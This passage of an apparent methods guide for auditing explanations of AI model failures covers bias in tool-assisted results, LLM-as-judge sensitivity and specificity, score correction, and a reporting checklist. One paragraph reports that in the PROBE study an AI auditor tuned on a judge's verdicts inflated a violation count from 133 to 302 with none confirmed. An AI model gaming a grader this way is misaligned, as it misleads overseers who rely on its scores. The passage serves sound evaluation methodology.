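Shared mistakes are far more damaging. Suppose that in nine of the 30 cases that favour the tool, its output misled the reference team into accepting the tool's wrong cause and rejecting the baseline's right one. Correcting those nine would leave both investigators with 189 right explanations, so the tool would show no gain. Correcting just three such mistakes, 1% of the audit, would lower the test statistic to 3.4, below the conventional significance threshold of 3.84.

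### Automated judges

Grading hundreds of explanations by hand is slow, so auditors may want a language model to judge whether each one matches the established cause. The reliability of such judges varies widely. *LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) used one for a similar task, deciding whether reported software flaws matched the evidence for known vulnerabilities. The judge agreed with two blinded experts on 48 of 50 findings and wrongly rejected real matches in the other two.

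A judge in *PROBE* (2026), which concerns policy violations by AI agents, did much worse. It flagged 159 of 207 cases, while people flagged 42. It caught 38 of those 42, a sensitivity of 90%, but its specificity was only 27%. The task was clear, since the two human annotators disagreed on only one case.

High agreement between judges does not show that they are right. In *SciIntBench* (2026), a test of whether models follow norms of research integrity, two judges agreed with each other on 96.3% of responses. When people graded a sample of 1,000 responses, each judge agreed with the human consensus on only about 91%. Easy cases can also inflate agreement, so *Translating Natural Language to Strategic Temporal Specifications via LLMs* (2026) excluded exact matches and empty answers when measuring it.

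Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how a judge's mistakes distort a score. If θ is the true accuracy, then

judged accuracy = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ).

One example is a judge that accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones. In the 300-case audit, this judge would score the baseline at 66% instead of its true 60%, and the tool-assisted investigator at 69.6% instead of its true 66%. The measured gain would shrink from 6 points to 3.6.

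An auditor who knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity can solve the equation for θ, but measuring them requires human-graded cases. In one example with this judge, Lee, Zeng and colleagues needed about 200 such cases to get a 95% interval narrower than ten points, even with unlimited machine-graded cases. For an audit of 300 failures, people might as well grade everything. Automated judges are more useful when the same judge will grade thousands of explanations.

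The correction can also mislead if the judge's error rates differ between the two investigators. If the judge accepted 45% of the baseline's wrong explanations but only 30% of the tool-assisted investigator's, the baseline would score 72% and appear better. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a similar reversal in a comparison of two language models on biology questions. Correcting both models' scores with the same estimates of the judge's accuracy favoured the worse model with high confidence. Auditors should therefore measure the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately for each investigator.

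Technical detail from a tool might make an explanation more convincing, which could lead a judge to treat investigators differently. Auditors can test for this by removing the detail and grading again. *The Profit Alignment Problem* (2026) used a similar check, regrading 3,600 trials with the models' reasoning hidden from the judges. The new labels matched the originals 94% of the time, and the effect under study barely changed (from 6.8 to 6.7 points).

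Developers who tune a tool using a judge's verdicts may raise its score without improving the tool. *PROBE* used its judge's verdicts to help train an AI auditor. During training, the judge's count of violations of one policy rose from 133 to 302, but a fixed rule confirmed none of them. The final audit should therefore use a judge that was not used to develop the tool.

An audit must give the established cause to the judge and withhold it from the investigators. In *Wrong and More Confident* (2026), an experiment with economics exam questions, only the judge received the verified answers. A second judge from another company regraded a sample and rejected only six of the 1,491 answers that the first judge had marked correct.

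The case file can also leak the answer. In 26 of Buckley's cases, the referral letter did not mention the diagnosis, and CaBot's first choice was right in only six of them (23.1%), compared with 48.6% overall. Those patients may also have been harder to diagnose, but the gap is large enough to justify checking for leaks. After an audit, the registrar should search the case files for the established causes and report separate results for the cases whose files did not reveal the answer.

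### What to report

Readers need enough detail to recalculate the results and see which cases are missing. Karvonen and colleagues give a useful model of case flow, a table that shows how many claims about each model remained after each filter. A report on an audit of explanations should include:

1. The number of failures that the registrar recorded and drew, and the number that the reference team investigated and settled, with separate counts for natural failures, planted causes and false leads.
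2. Every exclusion, with the reason, and whether the person who made the decision had seen the explanations.
3. The chance each failure had of selection and of each kind of check, and any weights used in the analysis.
4. The questions, the levels of cause and the definitions of the error classes, with the date on which the auditors fixed them.
5. The reference standard for each case, and the share of planted causes that the reference team found.
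6. The number of undetermined cases, and the range of accuracy they allow.
7. What the baseline investigator received, including transcripts, access to the model, time and money.
8. A table of the cases that both investigators, only one or neither explained correctly.
9. The number of explanations in each error class, and how much of each failure remained after the proposed fix.
10. The number of guesses allowed, the results for the first guess and the full list, and the match rate for mismatched pairs.
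11. The share of right explanations at each level of stated confidence, and the Brier score.
12. The reviewers' first gradings, and any automated judge's sensitivity and specificity for each investigator.
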